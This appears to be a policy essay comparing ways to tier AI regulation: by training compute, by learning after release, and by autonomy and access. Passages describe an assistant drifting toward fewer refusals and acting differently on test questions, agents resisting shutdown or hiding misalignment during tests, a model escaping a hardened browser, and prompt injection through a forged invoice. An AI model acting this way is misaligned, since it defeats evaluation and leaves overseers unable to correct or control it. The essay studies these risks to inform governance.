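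The harm from a false alarm also depends on the duties it triggers. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that a crude threshold does little damage when it leads only to registration or reporting, since the worst result is some unnecessary paperwork. A ban on certain uses would need a better measure of risk. By this standard, compute is a reasonable trigger for SB 53, which mostly requires disclosure. It is harder to justify for the EU's heavier duties, although a developer can contest the classification.

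The case for using training compute as a first filter depends on few dangerous models falling below the threshold, because nobody sends models below it for further testing. If a harmless model falls above the threshold, later tests can correct the mistake.

### Ability without more training compute

The AI researcher Sara Hooker expected fixed compute thresholds to fail because "the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and rapidly changing", as she argued in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024; quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, 2026).

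Better training methods are one reason a fixed compute threshold becomes outdated. Suppose they become three times as efficient each year, as in Anthropic's illustration of a normal year. A developer could then match a model that needed 10^25 FLOP with about 3.3 × 10^24 a year later and 1.1 × 10^24 the year after that. Equally capable models would fall further below the threshold each year.

At the same time, the biggest models keep growing. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects that 165 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and 81 will exceed 10^26. Regulators who want to cover only the most advanced models would have to keep raising the compute threshold, but those worried about a fixed danger, such as help with making a pathogen, would have to keep lowering it, because a model doesn't become less dangerous when a better one comes out. The AI Act defines its strictest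 class by comparison with the most advanced models, which favours raising the threshold. The Commission can change the threshold, or add other indicators, without a new law.

The compute used in reinforcement learning can also be counted. Generating a token takes about two operations per active parameter, and training on it takes about six more. If the example model generated 1.25 trillion tokens of attempts at practice tasks and trained on all of them, this would add 10^24 FLOP and bring the model to the EU threshold. SB 53 explicitly includes reinforcement learning, and the European Commission counts compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, so a developer that counted only training on the original text would report too little.

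Tiers based on training compute are harder to apply to small amounts of further training. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the compute used for pre-training, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. A developer could therefore change a model's behaviour considerably while barely increasing its total training compute.

Distillation creates a larger gap. Suppose a developer uses 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train a "teacher" model with 500 billion active parameters. The teacher then generates a trillion tokens of private training text, which takes 10^24 FLOP. A "student" with 50 billion active parameters trains on 15 trillion tokens, including that text, which takes another 4.5 × 10^24 FLOP. Under the Commission's guidelines, the student's total includes the compute used to generate the text but not the compute used to train the teacher. The total is therefore 5.5 × 10^24 FLOP,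 little more than half the EU limit, even if the student can do most of what the teacher can.

*California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them* (Curl, 2025) suggests that California may need to count the teacher's compute. This would close the gap in principle, but the student's developer may not know the figure if another company trained the teacher. New York tried a different solution in the first version of the RAISE Act, which also covered distilled models that cost more than $5 million in compute, according to a client alert on the legal site Mondaq. The legislature has since replaced that version.

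Letting a model reason for longer or attempt a task repeatedly when it is used adds nothing to its training compute. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that this extra computation could make a model below a threshold as powerful as one above it. The gains have limits, since an older model may be unable to make good use of 100,000 times as much computation. If the trigger also counted computation at the time of use, a model's tier would depend on how it was used, so the same model could be in one tier when a student asks it a quick question and in another when a company runs it on a problem for a week.

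### A model that keeps training

Suppose the developer of the example model releases it at 9 × 10^24 FLOP and keeps training it every day on what its users write. At an illustrative 24 billion tokens a day, this training adds 1.44 × 10^22 FLOP daily, so the model would cross the EU threshold after about 69 days and California's after more than 17 years.

EU law does not completely settle whether these updates count. In its guidelines, the European Commission treats everything a developer does to its model after the first large training run, including after release, as part of the same model's life. It tells developers to monitor their compute throughout that life and to include any compute that directly updates the model's parameters, which suggests that the daily updates count. But the guidelines also quote a passage from the Act's introduction that describes cumulative compute as work to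 improve a model "prior to deployment". A developer could argue from this passage that training after release does not count. The guidelines are not binding, so the EU's Court of Justice would make the final decision.

If the updates do count, the developer should give notice before day 69. The duty to notify begins when it becomes known that the model will cross the compute threshold, and a company that plans daily updates at a steady rate can calculate this before release. The warning could therefore come more than two months before the crossing, which is one of the better features of the compute trigger.

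Crossing the compute threshold may mean very little, because compute measures how much a model was trained, not what it learned. The model on day 70 will be almost the same as on day 69, and two months of customer questions may have taught it nothing dangerous. It could also have learned a harmful behavior in its first week, before it reached the threshold.

How training is divided can matter more than how much of it there is. Suppose the developer instead gives each of a million customers a private copy and trains each copy on that customer's 24,000 tokens a day. The total compute is the same, but each copy gains only 1.44 × 10^16 FLOP a day. Unless regulators add the copies' compute together, each copy would need about 190,000 years of updates to reach the stricter tier. Yet private copies are harder to test than one shared model because each can develop differently.

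Storage-based learning avoids the trigger entirely, because it doesn't update any parameters and so adds nothing to the training total.

### Changes made by another company

The European Commission has a separate test for a company that modifies someone else's model. In principle, the company takes on a developer's duties only if its changes significantly affect the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a practical indicator, the Commission asks whether the modification used more than a third as much compute as training the original model.

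For the example model, a third of the original training compute is 3 × 10^24 FLOP. A company that trained its own copy on 24 billion tokens a day would pass that threshold after about 208 days. Ordinary fine-tuning, at 1% of the original compute, would use less than a thirtieth of that amount. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications may meet the test now and says the test is mainly meant for the future.

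It chose a fraction because a fixed number would have treated modifiers of small and large models differently. Training on a billion tokens takes ten times as much compute if the model has ten times as many active parameters.

The rule gives odd results when the original model's training compute is secret. A modifier that cannot find out or estimate that figure must use a threshold of a third of 10^25 FLOP if the model is in the systemic-risk class, and a third of 10^23 FLOP if it is not. The example model is just outside the class, so the company would take on a developer's duties in under three days instead of 208, only because it didn't know how much compute the original developer had used.

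It may also be unclear who is modifying a model. When a customer fine-tunes a model on the original developer's servers, the Commission considers control of the weights an important factor. If a company hosts a model that its customers' work continually updates, the company may therefore still be responsible for the changes.

### Regulating the developer instead

Some critics of compute thresholds would regulate companies instead of models. A regulator would decide which developers are large or advanced enough to need supervision, then examine their testing, security and internal use of AI. It would not need to recalculate a model's compute every time the model changed. A company that trained a powerful model would also remain covered when it sold a smaller model trained to imitate it.

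Most of the requirements in California's SB 53 apply only when a developer has both a model above the compute threshold and more than $500 million in revenue (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). According to the Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, Michigan's House Bill 4668 has no compute threshold and covers anyone who has spent at least $100 million in the past year and $5 million on a single model.

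Money is an imperfect measure too. Curl gives the example of Airbnb, which uses Alibaba's Qwen models extensively. If Airbnb fine-tuned one for customer service and the law counted the compute used to train the original model, Airbnb might qualify as a large frontier developer. Curl would limit the term to companies with a substantial AI development business. The law could still miss a small company with a very capable distilled model, and California's legislators acknowledged in SB 53 that they might need another law for such cases. A year later, *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie report whose lead writer was Scott Singer, still left open which companies to cover.

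Continual learning gives one more reason to regulate developers, because a regular report from a developer can cover many small updates that would not justify a report individually. SB 53 requires large developers to send to the state, normally every three months, summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. They must also explain how they decide that a model has changed enough to need a new public report, so a company whose model learns every day would have to say how it adds up small changes.

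Learning after release can reduce the developer's control. In *When AI Models Can Continually Learn*, Wilf-Townsend (2025) imagines a developer that takes effective precautions against racial discrimination. A software company then retrains the model for insurers, and an insurance agent unintentionally teaches it to discriminate just by using it. The agent may not know how to detect or prevent the change, and the original developer, which has that expertise, did not make it. Rules about how that developer trained and tested its model would do little to stop this.

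How serious this problem is depends largely on where the learning happens. A developer that hosts every customer's copy can test samples, limit what the copies learn and restore an earlier version, and a regulator can reasonably require these measures. If the model runs and learns on the insurance agent's computer, the developer may never see the change. Wilf-Townsend suggests that regulators might then either look at individual copies, which could threaten users' privacy, or restrict in advance how developers let their models change.

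## The case for tiers based on how a system learns

Any rule on how models may change after release has to separate risky learning from harmless learning. Tiers based on learning use that distinction to classify systems. A system that stays the same after testing goes in a low tier, and one that could become very different goes in a high tier, regardless of what either can do at release.

### Why test results expire

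The argument is that a test result describes the system that testers examined, and a system that learns from use changes after testing. Its test results therefore become less and less informative about the product people are using, until nobody should rely on them.

In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), Fazl Barez applies this to an imaginary coding assistant called CodeBot. Before release, testers find that CodeBot refuses to write malware, gives limited help with known security flaws and writes secure code by default. If its weights then stay fixed, those findings hold until the next version. Barez contrasts this with a CodeBot that updates its weights whenever a programmer accepts, rejects or corrects one of its suggestions.

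Over six months, security researchers discuss software flaws with CodeBot for legitimate reasons, and it becomes better at exploiting such flaws. Other users object when it refuses a request. Most of them turn out to be honest, so CodeBot learns that an objection usually means the request was fine, and it refuses less often. It may also learn to recognise the formal, systematic style of test questions and answer them more cautiously than ordinary ones. The original test results no longer describe CodeBot accurately, although nobody attacked it or meant to change it in these ways.

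Safety training is vulnerable because it has no protected place in the network. The same weights help a model refuse requests and write code, and learning can change both. Neural networks also tend to lose old skills as they learn new ones, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) say in *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains* that this is why current language models are largely static, and they warn that a model could unlearn its safety training by accident. A fix for forgetting that preserved coding skill might not preserve refusals, and users would complain much sooner about losing the coding skill than about losing the refusals. Stephanie Chan's keynote *What happens after we solve continual learning?* adds that many alignment methods, like many evaluations, assume a single unchanging model.

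The weak point in the argument is the assumption that test results no longer describe a system once it has changed. An assistant that has noted a user's nut allergy differs from the one the testers saw, but their finding that it refuses to write malware probably still holds. The argument shows only that a test result can become outdated. How soon that happens depends on how often learning changes the behaviour the test measured.

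Barez's article describes such a safety result as having a half-life. If each day of learning has a 0.1% chance of undoing the result, it has an 84% chance of still holding after 180 days (0.999^180) and a half-life of about 693 days. If the daily chance is 1%, the figures are 16% and 69 days. The argument alone gives no reason to expect one rate over the other. *R-BED* (2026), a proposed framework for evaluating AI systems, would at least make the assumption explicit by giving each approval an expiry date and a list of conditions that cancel it.

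The law has the same problem with audits. Wilf-Townsend points out that an audit can establish how much a model could help someone build a biological weapon when it goes on sale. A pharmaceutical company or university laboratory might then slowly add to that ability without meaning to. If every user's copy develops separately, there will be at least as many models to audit as users.

Liability also becomes harder to assign, as with the insurance agent who unknowingly taught a model to discriminate. It is easier to assign when someone deliberately teaches a model to break the law, though Wilf-Townsend notes that such people may be hard to find or unable to pay.

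Test results for frozen models also go out of date. Goemans and colleagues describe several ways to improve a model's performance without changing the model, such as giving it more computation during use, better tools, or access to restricted data. For example, Google DeepMind's Big Sleep combined a language model with a code browser and a debugger, and became the first agent of its kind to discover a previously unknown security flaw. A test of the model alone could easily have missed that ability.

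*Deployed Reinforcement Learning should be Continual* (2026) goes further and denies that fixed systems are safer, because the world changes around them and they either get worse or need people to step in, both of which carry risks. A fraud detector that never learns will miss new kinds of fraud. But this is a better argument for updating systems than for letting them update themselves, since a developer can also train a new version, test it and then release it. That is slower, and how much the delay matters will vary by product.

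### Testing paths instead of snapshots

If no single test can describe a system that learns, testers could study how it changes. Pacchiardi and colleagues propose evaluating trajectories, meaning how a system's behaviour develops with experience. They want to know what kinds of behaviour a system can develop and how likely each one is, and to forecast how a particular copy will develop.

Before release, testers would put many copies of the system through long series of simulated experiences in a sandbox, an isolated test environment. They would script some of the experiences, including attacks. Others would come from simulated users reacting to what the system did, and some copies would choose their own next steps. At intervals, the testers would switch learning off, measure the system's abilities and tendencies, and switch learning back on.

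CodeBot's developer might simulate six months of work with programmers, some of whom object to refusals, and record the refusal rate every simulated week. The developer could use those records to train a monitor that predicts, from a copy's current state and its next inputs, whether the copy will soon refuse too few requests. After release, the developer could use the monitor to intervene before that happened.

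Switching learning off during the tests also deals with a difficulty in Barez's article. A system under constant evaluation could learn from the evaluations and get better at passing them without getting safer. With learning off, the system will not learn the test questions, although it may still recognise that it is being tested.

Sandbox runs could reveal failures that nobody had predicted. Pacchiardi and colleagues imagine a medical assistant that learns from empathetic conversations and becomes worse at reasoning about patients' privacy, a danger few people would think to list. But the testers still have to choose what to measure at each pause, and they would miss this change if they didn't test how the assistant reasons about privacy.

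Sandbox tests could also miss rare paths. If 1 copy in 1,000 goes wrong in ordinary use, there is a 74% chance that 300 sandbox runs would include no bad copy (0.999^300). Testers would need about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. A product with a million separate copies would have about 1,000 bad ones.

Forecasting may have the same limits as it does for the weather. In a chaotic system, a small initial difference δ₀ between two copies grows roughly like this:

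δ(*t*) = δ₀e^(λ*t*)

Here *t* is time and λ measures how fast the copies separate. If the difference between them doubled every week, it would grow about a thousandfold in ten weeks. Measuring the starting point ten times more precisely would extend a useful forecast by only 3.3 weeks.

A system might also have several stable patterns of behaviour and settle into one of them because of its early experiences. Even if every sandbox run ends in a harmless pattern, a harmful one may exist, and an attacker could search for inputs that lead to it. Pacchiardi and colleagues consider it an open question how often either problem arises in real systems. They suggest that developers choose more predictable kinds of learning, such as learning that stops after a set amount of experience, or update rules that make copies with different histories grow more alike.

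### Bounded, legible and shared learning

Learning is bounded if it can change a system only a limited amount from the version that testers saw. For example, an assistant might keep at most 50 short notes and delete the oldest to make room. Testers can fill all 50 places with the worst notes they can think of and see how it behaves. They have no equivalent test for a model that updates all its weights every night with no limit on the total change. Resetting the system to the tested version every month would also set a bound, but it would erase what the system had learned.

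The size of a change is only a rough guide to its effect, though. A single note that payments no longer need approval could affect an agent's behavior more than a thousand notes about formatting.

Learning is legible if people can read what the system has learned. *Stateless Language Agents* (2026) describes a design in which no agent carries anything forward in its own conversation. Everything that lasts is kept in the surrounding software, where people can inspect it, save it and restore an earlier state. A change to a model's weights, by contrast, appears only as many slightly different numbers.

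Legibility makes repairs easier. A developer can delete a harmful document from a memory store, but Barez's article compares removing a harmful pattern from a model's weights to brain surgery, and researchers cannot yet do it reliably. Restoring an older copy of the weights would remove the pattern but also erase everything useful the model had learned since. Better tools might narrow this gap. If researchers knew, for example, which 50 features inside a network produce refusals, they could check that those features still worked after each batch of updates. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative article describes this approach as promising, but says that methods for tracking such features as a model learns are not mature.

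Learning stored as readable text can still go wrong. *Context Scaling* (2026) warns that poisoned summaries and memories can carry errors from one session to the next, and that repeated updates to stored information can shift what a system refuses to do, even though its weights stay fixed. Text files are also easy to copy from one agent to another. Someone still has to read them, and an agent that writes 500 notes a day will soon produce more than its owner is willing to check.

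How widely systems share what they learn determines how many people a bad lesson affects. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), which covers systems that predict how their surroundings will respond, warns that shared model versions and feedback loops can make robots at different sites fail together.

At the 0.1% daily risk, about 165,000 of a million private copies that learn independently would have lost the safety property after 180 days. If a million users shared one copy, there would be an 84% chance that nobody was affected and a 16% chance that everybody was. The average number of people affected is the same in both cases, but society may cope much better with scattered failures than with simultaneous ones. But private copies are much harder to test, so sharing is a good reason to require a test before an update goes out and a weaker reason to prefer private copies.

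So far, the weight-based learning that companies have successfully released has been shared across users. The Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* explains that Cursor's Tab model learns only which suggested edits programmers accept, from more than 400 million requests a day. A single user's sessions do not provide enough data to train a model this way.

### A score for each layer

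Tallam (2026), in *Layered Mutability*, combines several of these considerations in a score. It divides an agent into five layers, from its original training to its later weight changes, and estimates how hard each one is to govern:

score = change rate × effect × (1 − reversibility) / (observability + 0.05)

Each input lies between 0 and 1. Effect is how strongly a change in the layer influences the agent's later behaviour, and observability is how easily people can see the change. The 0.05 keeps the score from becoming enormous when observability is near zero.

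| Layer | Change rate | Effect | Reversibility | Observability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.07 |
| Post-training | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| Self-description | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.02 |
| Memory | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| Weight changes | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.90 |

Memory scores 0.70 × 0.80 × 0.65 / 0.60, or 0.61, and weight changes score 0.20 × 1.00 × 0.90 / 0.20, or 0.90. The self-description, a file in which an agent keeps an account of its own character and role, changes most often but has the lowest score because people can easily read it and restore the old text. Weight changes have the highest score even though they happen less than a third as often as memory changes. If they happened as often as memory changes, their score would be 3.15.

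Tallam chose the inputs as illustrations and describes the score as "a conceptual instrument, not a calibrated benchmark". Changing the inputs can change the ranking. For example, lowering the observability of memory from 0.55 to 0.35 raises memory's score to 0.91, just above that of weight changes. A company that had to fill in the numbers for its own product would have an incentive to choose optimistic ones. The formula also leaves out how many users share a change and what harm the system could do.

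The most useful lesson from Tallam's paper is probably that learning by storing information can deserve nearly as much attention as learning by changing weights. Tallam also warns against examining the layers separately. A small experiment of Tallam's suggests that restoring an agent's old self-description may not undo the effects of the new one, because the self-description affects what the agent stores in memory. Reviewers should therefore schedule reviews according to the deepest layer that is changing, even if another layer is easier to read.

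### Agents trained for long-term goals

Another version of the case is based on how developers trained a system, whether or not it keeps learning after release. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022) made an early proposal of this kind for reinforcement learning. Regulators would receive full documentation of how a system learned its behaviour, including the set-ups its designers considered and rejected. The white paper treated a longer planning horizon as neither good nor bad in itself.

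Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, argued for much stricter rules on long-term planning agents, which are systems designed to prefer whichever plan they expect to serve a goal best over a long period. Reinforcement learning agents with distant goals are the central example. Cohen and colleagues argued that developers should not be allowed to build sufficiently capable long-term planning agents, and that governments should strictly control the resources needed to build them.

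Their reasoning starts from what such an agent would gain by resisting control. Suppose an agent can earn one unit of reward a year for ten years, with a 10% chance at the start of each year that people will switch it off for good. It can expect about 5.9 units if it accepts that risk and 10 if it prevents shutdown. An agent that cared only about today's reward would gain almost nothing by resisting, because the chance of a shutdown today is about 0.03%. The incentive to resist therefore grows with how far ahead the agent plans, though it matters only if the agent can prevent a shutdown.

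Testing does not solve the problem, because an agent that recognises a test has the same reason to behave well until the test ends. Michael Cohen said on the Center for AI Policy's podcast in 2024 that tricking agents into revealing themselves might work for years, then fail on the first agent able to see through the trick. On this view, a reassuring test result is not good evidence that a very capable agent is safe, even at the time of the test.

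The proposal still needs a measure of capability. Cohen and colleagues would treat a system as "dangerously capable" if it was trained with enough resources that it might have the dangerous abilities. Osogami (2025) points out in *AI agents should be regulated based on autonomous action sequences* that training compute is the only specific criterion they suggest. In the interview, Cohen was unsure whether the limit should be 10 to the power of twenty-something or thirty-something FLOP. He would exempt systems that purely imitate people.

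The case for tiers based on how a system learns depends heavily on whether reinforcement learning produces agents that pursue reward for its own sake. Cohen's argument assumes that the agent cannot rule out tampering with its reward signal as a way to succeed. He conceded that many people would refuse a machine that gave them any experience they wanted, and that nobody understands the brain well enough to explain why. Language models first learn by imitating what people write, so they might pick up some of the same reluctance.

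In 2024, Cohen considered chatbots reinforcement learners only in a weak sense, because most of their strength came from imitation. Reinforcement learning has since become much more important. In January 2026, Barber and Denain wrote in Epoch AI's newsletter that practice environments for reinforcement learning were now central to how leading companies train their models. They cited a report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on such environments in a year.

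A trigger that covered all reinforcement learning would therefore apply to nearly every leading model. A narrower one would have to specify how long a goal must last to count as long-term. A model that has practised thousands of one-hour coding tasks doesn't obviously qualify, while one that has learned to run a simulated business for a year probably does. Cohen has proposed a design that avoids long-term goals. The agent would work in a sealed room and pursue only rewards it received before the door opened. He admitted the design would be inconvenient for many commercial uses.

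### What the tiers would look like

A scheme that used learning after release as its trigger might have four tiers, each adding to the safeguards of the one before:

| Tier | Systems | Added safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Frozen, or learn only within a conversation | Tests of each version before release |
| 2 | Keep a limited number of readable notes for one user | A record of every change; users can read, delete and reset the notes |
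| 3 | Keep readable notes that have no limit or reach other users, or make limited hidden changes for one user | Long sandbox runs before release; expiry dates for test results; checks on anything that passes between users |
| 4 | Make hidden changes that have no limit or reach other users | Saved copies of earlier weights; tests before updates reach users; a way to pause learning |

A separate rule for training could forbid agents that have long-term goals and exceed a certain level of ability until researchers have valid safety tests for them.

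Developers would know a product's tier early, because they choose how it will learn when they design it. They also would not need a list of possible harms, which is an advantage against novel failures. Some attempts to avoid a higher tier might even be welcome. A company that replaced hidden weight updates with short, readable notes to reach a lower tier would make its product easier to inspect and repair. However, the rule would need a strict test of readability, or companies could store compressed data that only the model could interpret.

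The scheme has the same weakness that the phone keyboard illustrated. It would put Cursor's Tab model, which only suggests edits to code, in tier 4 and a frozen model with Astra's hacking skills in tier 1. Supporters could answer that the tiers show how long a test result will stay valid, not how serious the danger is, but a regulator with a limited budget has to consider both.

### Where to draw the line

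The main objection to a learning-based trigger is that it may fail to separate today's products. If only weight updates count, nearly every leading product falls in the lowest tier. Wilf-Townsend wrote in December 2025 that no AI company had released a general-purpose model that updates itself through everyday use. If memory and context also count, nearly every product falls in a high tier, because Pacchiardi and colleagues describe both as already widely used.

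Neither line would help much in predicting failures. In the earlier example, 5 of 200 systems will produce a novel failure. Flagging 190 of the 200 systems at random would catch 4.75 of those 5 on average, so a trigger that flagged 190 and caught all 5 would hardly do better than chance. A trigger that flagged only 2 systems could catch at most 2 of the 5.

The distinction between context and weights is also less clear in the mathematics than it sounds. *Learning without training* (2025) studied the transformer, the design behind most language models. Part of each transformer block collects information from the context and passes a signal to a small network, which multiplies it by weights *W*. Suppose that adding some context changes the signal from *a* to *a*′. The network would give the same output for the old signal if its weights changed by:

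Δ*W* = *W*(*a*′ − *a*)*a*ᵀ / ‖*a*‖²

As an example with single numbers instead of long lists, suppose the weight *W* is 2, the signal without the context *a* is 3, and the signal with the context *a*′ is 4. Adding the context raises the output from 2 × 3 = 6 to 2 × 4 = 8. Raising the weight to 8/3 would also produce 8 without the context, since 8/3 × 3 = 8. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025) extends the result to more realistic transformer blocks.

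A rule that assumes only weight updates can really change a model's behaviour is therefore hard to defend. But the equivalence between adding context and changing weights covers only a single calculation. The weights never actually change, the matching weight change varies with the text, and the effect disappears when the context is removed. A rule can still reasonably depend on how long a change lasts and how easily people can find and undo it.

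That suggests the best reply to the objection is to stop treating learning as a yes-or-no property. Among products with memory, one assistant may keep a short list of preferences that its user can edit, while another rewrites its own working instructions and passes them to every agent in a company. The first belongs in tier 2 of the scheme above and the second in tier 3. Regulators would have to define "limited" and "readable", and companies would argue over borderline cases, but most products would no longer end up in the same tier.

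A nearly empty top tier can be useful too, and the EU Code already requires one for capability. Companies have strong reasons to develop tier 4 products, because their models encounter the most informative problems only after release. The Dwarkesh Podcast's host imagines that by the end of 2027 an AI could work with someone for a week, receive a thumbs up, and have that week's lessons trained into the base model everyone uses. That kind of approval wore down CodeBot's refusals. Barez expects large-scale continual learning to take longer to arrive. Rules written now would impose little burden if he is right, though they would not address the memory systems people already use.

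For those systems, supporters can accept a tier that covers many systems if its safeguards take little effort. *Context Scaling* recommends keeping versions of memories as well as models, and recording which memory, tool output or update led to a harmful decision. A company can do much of this automatically. The records would help investigators find the cause of a failure and remove it from other copies, though they would not prevent the first failure.

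Regulators could also set a system's tier by how much its behaviour has changed since its last full test, regardless of how it learns. Developers could then no longer avoid the rule by using memory files. But regulators would lose the early warning that makes a learning-based trigger attractive, because testers can measure a change in behaviour only after it has happened.

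## Tiers based on autonomy and access, and the record of the driving levels

A tier based on learning indicates how long a test result is likely to hold, but not how much damage the system could do in the meantime. That depends largely on what people have connected the system to and whether anyone checks its actions before they take effect. Other proposals therefore base their tiers on access and autonomy.

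Suppose a small company uses the same model in two ways. In a chat window, an accountant pastes in some invoices and asks which are overdue. If the model gets one wrong, the accountant reads a wrong answer. Then the company gives the model the login for its bank account and lets it pay suppliers overnight. The same mistake, or a forged invoice containing hidden instructions for the model, now sends money to a stranger. The model has the same weights in both cases, so it would get the same score on a capability test, and it doesn't learn anything in either.

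### Limiting damage without knowing its cause

The case for this trigger is strongest for novel failures. A company can't estimate how likely a failure is if nobody has thought of it, but it can often limit the damage any failure could do. If the bank refuses to let the agent pay out more than £500 a day, a week of unnoticed failure costs at most £3,500, whether the cause is a bug, a fraudster or a model with aims of its own. The company can set this limit without listing the possible harms first.

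Access is also easy to establish from a product's list of permissions, though the permissions have to be considered together. An agent that can both read a private inbox and send messages to outside addresses can leak the inbox, even though each permission is ordinary on its own.

Some harms don't require the system to have any access, such as when a chatbot explains how to make a pathogen and a person makes it. Limits on access also work only if the system can't get around them. Astra broke out of a hardened browser during OpenAI's tests, so a list of the permissions its users had granted would understate what it could reach. Assigning a very capable model to a tier by its access therefore requires knowing something about its capabilities.

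### A scale based on the user's role

People graded the autonomy of machines long before language models existed. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for remotely operated undersea vehicles. For AI agents, it adopts a five-level scale from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), by Feng, McDonald and Zhang. They define autonomy as how far developers have designed an agent to work without its user's involvement, and name each level after the user's role.

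| Level | User's role | Who does what | How the user can intervene |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and leads; the agent helps when called on | Controls the whole task |
| 2 | Collaborator | Both plan and work, often in parallel | Edits the plan, or takes over the agent's work at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads for long periods and asks for expertise and preferences | Comments, pauses the work and requests changes |
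| 4 | Approver | The agent works alone until it meets an obstacle or an action that needs consent | Approves, refuses or supplies a password |
| 5 | Observer | The agent makes every decision | Reads the logs and can press an emergency off switch |

Feng and colleagues give the example of an agent whose user wants to understand how generative AI has affected the American economy. At Level 1, the agent suggests search terms while the user browses. At Level 2, it drafts a plan, and the user might do the data analysis and leave the reading to the agent. A Level 3 agent does most of the work but checks its references with the user along the way. A Level 4 agent shows its plan without waiting for comments and interrupts the user only for things like a key that a data tool requires. At Level 5, the user receives a finished report. The model, tools and computer are the same at every level, so developers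 can choose an agent's autonomy separately from its capability.

Feng and colleagues also distinguish autonomy from agency, which depends partly on an agent's tools. An agent that can use only a calculator might run all day without supervision, while one that can browse the web and run code might ask its user before every step. A tier scheme based on autonomy alone would put the calculator agent higher, so most sensible versions of this trigger have to consider access as well. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) makes a similar distinction and reserves its top level for agents that can pass some of their authority to other agents.

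But the scales don't all measure the same thing. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) compares one that starts with systems doing a single automated task and rises with the range of tasks, and others that depend on the role of the user. An agent that did one narrow job without supervision would be near the bottom of the first kind of scale and near the top of the second. A law that referred to "level 4 autonomy" without naming a scale would therefore be close to meaningless.

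### Certifying an agent's level

Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body certify the highest level at which an agent may operate. The developer would submit a working agent and an "autonomy case", evidence that the agent operates at a certain level and no higher. The certificate would lapse if the agent's specifications or surroundings changed, for example if it gained a tool for editing databases. A minor change might need only a quick review.

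This would be awkward for storage-based learning. The specifications include the agent's prompts. If they also include its stored notes, an agent that writes notes every day would invalidate its certificate every day. If they don't, an agent could store a note that approvals are no longer necessary and remain certified.

To find an agent's level, evaluators would first run it without help. If it reached a target success rate, it would be Level 5. Otherwise they would add approvals, then advice, and so on until it reached the target. For example, if the target were 80% and an agent completed 40% of its tasks alone, 55% with approvals and 82% with advice as well, it would be Level 3.

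This method's weakness is that it measures how much help an agent needs, which can differ from how much it waits for permission. A clumsy agent that never asks permission might need constant help to succeed, and so receive a low level, even though it is the kind of agent that people should watch. Evaluators could correct for this by also counting the consequential actions an agent takes without consent.

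Approval may also provide little protection. If an agent requests 1,000 approvals a month and 10 of the actions would be harmful, an attentive user might refuse 9 of those and let 1 through, while a bored user might refuse 2 and let 8 through. The agent is at Level 4 in both cases. Feng and colleagues list such rubber-stamping as an unsolved problem and warn that a misaligned agent could exploit an inattentive user to gain more autonomy.

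### Reversibility in Singapore's framework

Singapore launched its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore governance framework for agentic AI launched* (2026) calls it the world's first governance framework specifically for agents that can plan and act by themselves. The Infocomm Media Development Authority, the government agency that wrote it, issued an updated version in May, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Updated Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*.

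Access and reversibility matter most in the first of the framework's four parts, which covers assessing and limiting risks in advance. To judge how bad a failure could be, an organisation considers how much error the task can tolerate, which sensitive data and outside systems the agent can reach, whether it can change things or only read them, and whether its actions are reversible. To judge how likely a failure is, the organisation considers factors such as the agent's autonomy and the complexity of its task. It then gives the agent only the tools and data the task needs.

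The second part is about human accountability. People should approve high-stakes or irreversible actions, and the organisation should check that this oversight still works, because people who receive many approval requests tend to stop reading them. An AI agent handling a shop's customer service might look up an order without asking, but need approval to permanently delete a customer's records.

Reversibility, like a spending limit, helps against novel failures because it works even when nobody understands the cause. A company can restore a deleted file from a backup without knowing why the agent deleted it. But somebody has to notice the problem in time, and some actions that look minor can't be undone. An agent can't take back an email after someone has read it.

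Singapore's framework does not sort agents into numbered tiers. It is voluntary, though Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* notes that organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do. The framework therefore guides companies on what to consider, but does not specify when a regulator should step in.

### What the driving levels describe

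Autonomy levels have a much longer record of public use in cars. SAE International, formerly the Society of Automotive Engineers, first published J3016, its standard defining six levels of driving automation, in January 2014. The US Department of Transportation later used these levels in federal policy, and the trade magazine Heavy Duty Trucking credits that move with making J3016 the de facto global standard.

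The levels divide three driving tasks between a human driver and the automated system: steering and controlling the speed, watching the road and responding to events, and taking over if the automation fails or reaches its limits.

| Level | Steers and controls speed | Watches the road | Takes over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: no automation | Person | Person | Person |
| 1: driver assistance | System does one, person does the other | Person | Person |
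| 2: partial automation | System | Person | Person |
| 3: conditional automation | System | System | Person, when the system asks |
| 4: high automation | System | System | System |
| 5: full automation | System | System | System |

Levels 4 and 5 differ in where the system can drive. Each automated feature has an operational design domain, the set of conditions its makers designed it for, such as certain roads, weather, speeds or times of day. A Level 4 car works only within its domain, whereas a Level 5 car, which does not exist yet, could go anywhere a person could drive. A slow shuttle on one university campus and a robotaxi that drives across San Francisco at night can both be Level 4, so a vehicle's level is not very informative unless its domain is also given.

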